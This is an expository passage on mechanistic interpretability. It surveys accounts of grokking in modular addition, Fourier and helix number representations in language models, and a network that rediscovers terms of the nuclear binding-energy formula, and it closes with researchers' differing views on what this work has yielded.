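The Fourier account describes what a modular addition network learns, but a full explanation of grokking must also cover how gradient descent finds the circuit and why good test accuracy comes so late. Nanda and colleagues' three phases describe when the circuit formed, but not why individual neurons come to follow waves of a single frequency.

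He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, attribute this to competition between frequencies within each neuron. At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts largest and whose input and output phases are best aligned grows exponentially faster than the rest and takes over the neuron. The researchers prove this for a simplified form of training and observe it in a two-layer network with 512 neurons that adds modulo 23.

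They also explain how the neurons combine. If the neurons square their inputs and their phases are evenly spread, the unwanted terms cancel. At each frequency, candidate c then gets a score proportional to

½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b−c))

Summed over all frequencies, these terms peak at the right answer, with peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the network would favour 8, with smaller peaks at 6 and 10. He et al. call this a "flawed indicator function" because a perfect one would be zero everywhere except the right answer. The two false peaks come from adding the embeddings before multiplying, as in the pizza algorithm. The clock formula contains only the first cosine.

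Most of these experiments trained the network on every possible pair, so it had no unseen pairs on which to grok. In separate experiments with a test set, He and colleagues describe grokking in three stages. The network first memorises the training pairs through a disturbed version of the same competition, then generalises in two stages as weight decay prunes the leftover noise and refines the waves. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' view that weight decay cleans up the network. Weight decay does not by itself explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformer kept only five frequencies, since the neurons in the network He and colleagues trained cover all 11 available frequencies.

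Other theories of grokking need no Fourier circuit. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, derive a delay in a model that has nothing to do with arithmetic. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1. It contains one useful number, x = εy, and a list z of random numbers unrelated to the label. The model computes

f = u·v·x + w·z

where u, v and the weights w are learned. When ε is small, training goes through two periods with very different speeds:

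1. The weights w quickly exploit chance correlations between the random numbers and the training labels. Training accuracy becomes high, but these correlations do not help on new data.
2. The product uv grows slowly, because a small ε gives it a weak training signal. As the useful number takes over the prediction, the weights on the random numbers shrink and test accuracy rises.

In this model, grokking does not require weight decay, and too much weight decay prevents it. In one experiment with 400 training examples, 360 random numbers and ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 pushed the useful coefficient back to zero. The model also fails if there are more random numbers than examples, because it can then fit the training labels without the useful number.

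Gning and Dohmatob's theory explains the delay in grokking better than the circuit account, but it assumes the useful feature is already in the input. A modular addition network has to construct its features, and the Fourier work explains that construction. The two accounts are compatible unless someone claims that grokking always requires a circuit like the Fourier one, or always requires weight decay.

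In 2024 Neil Mallinar and colleagues reported that grokking on arithmetic also occurs without a neural network, in kernel methods that repeatedly re-weight their input features and do not use backpropagation. These methods learned features with a structure suited to the same Fourier calculation. This supports the idea that the Fourier solution comes from the task as much as from transformers. An explanation of grokking on this task therefore cannot rely entirely on attention heads, neurons or gradient descent through layers.

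### Waves in language models that add

Language models rarely add modulo 113, but ordinary addition includes addition modulo 10, since the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. A wave that repeats every ten numbers can help with the last digit, and waves of period 2 or 5 can narrow it down further. For 36 + 59, a wave of period 10 indicates an answer ending in 5. To distinguish 95 from 85 or 105, a model also needs information about the answer's size, which a longer wave or a direct representation of magnitude could provide.

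*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) identifies periodic waves in the outputs of both attention and MLP layers and reports that they causally affect the model's answers. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark proposed that several mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line that represents the number's size, and add them with a version of the clock algorithm.

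The clearest estimate of how much the waves matter comes from the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that researchers later used to test transcoders. Setting them to zero eliminated about three quarters of the model's correct answers on addition. This does not mean the Fourier account predicts three quarters of the computation, because removing one necessary step can ruin an answer that depends on many other steps. Setting neurons to zero may also disrupt later layers in ways that have little to do with addition.

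The small networks have given researchers a good guess about how language models represent numbers, but weaker evidence about which algorithm they use to add them. Clock and pizza networks both place numbers on circles, so even a clear helix in a language model doesn't show how the model combines the two numbers.

### Learning physics from a network

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, asked whether the same style of analysis could reveal something about the world. They trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from the number of protons Z and neutrons N. One of these properties is binding energy, the energy needed to take a nucleus apart. Physicists approximate it with a formula from the 1930s:

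E = a_V A − a_S A^(2/3) − a_C (Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a_A (N − Z)²/A + δ(N, Z)

Here A is N + Z, and the coefficients come from measurements. The first term grows with the volume of the nucleus, and the last depends on whether Z and N are even or odd.

The researchers plotted the network's embeddings of Z and N along their main directions of variation, as others had done for modular addition, and found a helix. Stretching the helix shifted the predicted energies by a constant amount, much as the volume term would. Changing its radius had an effect like that of the (N − Z)² term. These interventions are better evidence than the shape alone, because the same plotting method can produce wave-like patterns from data that contain none.

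Kitouni and colleagues then compared the main directions in the last hidden layer with terms physicists already use. One closely matched the volume term and another the even-odd term. A third had a staircase pattern that is absent from the old formula but resembles a correction from the nuclear shell model, a later theory in which nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons are especially stable. These terms appeared without any physics in the training procedure, which is impressive. However, the researchers chose the matches from many possible pairs of directions and terms, and they do not estimate in the main text how close a match they would expect by chance.

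The researchers also used an automated search for equations that fit the hidden features. The resulting formula predicted binding energy better than the old one but was harder to interpret. The network was more accurate than the shell model, and the researchers were still trying to work out what its corrections meant. So far they have mostly recovered known physics.

### What researchers think the work has yielded

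Kitouni and colleagues, who are among the most optimistic, think researchers should ask what they can learn from a network about its data, as well as how it makes predictions. Modular addition supports this view only weakly. People learned an unfamiliar way to add on a circle from the network, by finding a midpoint and reading off a label, but nobody needed a better method of adding. The nuclear network would support the view much more strongly if its corrections led to a physical law that experiments then confirmed.

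He and colleagues make a more limited case for small tasks, which they think can reveal basic mechanisms that may apply more broadly. Fourier features are the best example, since researchers have found related waves in language models. Induction heads are another, if the claim is limited to copying. Extending that claim to few-shot learning shows how easily an explanation can become too broad when two abilities share a name.

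Part of the value of studying these circuits is in the methods and starting points it gave other research. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues suggested that the sudden formation of induction heads could link the study of circuits to the study of how models learn. Many experiments on stages of training have since made that link, although usually in small models. Yin and Steinhardt concluded from their results that when the same heads tend to score highly on two mechanisms, researchers can credit one mechanism with the other's effect. Ablations that spare one type of head are useful wherever this problem arises, whatever turns out to explain in-context learning.

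Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research is far less positive, and values the induction work mainly for its negative results. The history of the in-context learning claim partly supports his view, because the broadest version of the claim held up only until researchers distinguished the two kinds of head and the two kinds of measurement. His view is harder to reconcile with the modular addition work, which produced a detailed mechanism, a partial account of how training finds it, and a useful lead for studying language models.

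Barez and colleagues report growing calls for interpretability claims that other researchers can reproduce and could disprove. Olsson and colleagues' claim did well by that standard because it was precise enough to test, even though its broadest form now looks wrong. Yin and Steinhardt tested it by removing heads, and Şahin and colleagues tested it by changing the training loss.
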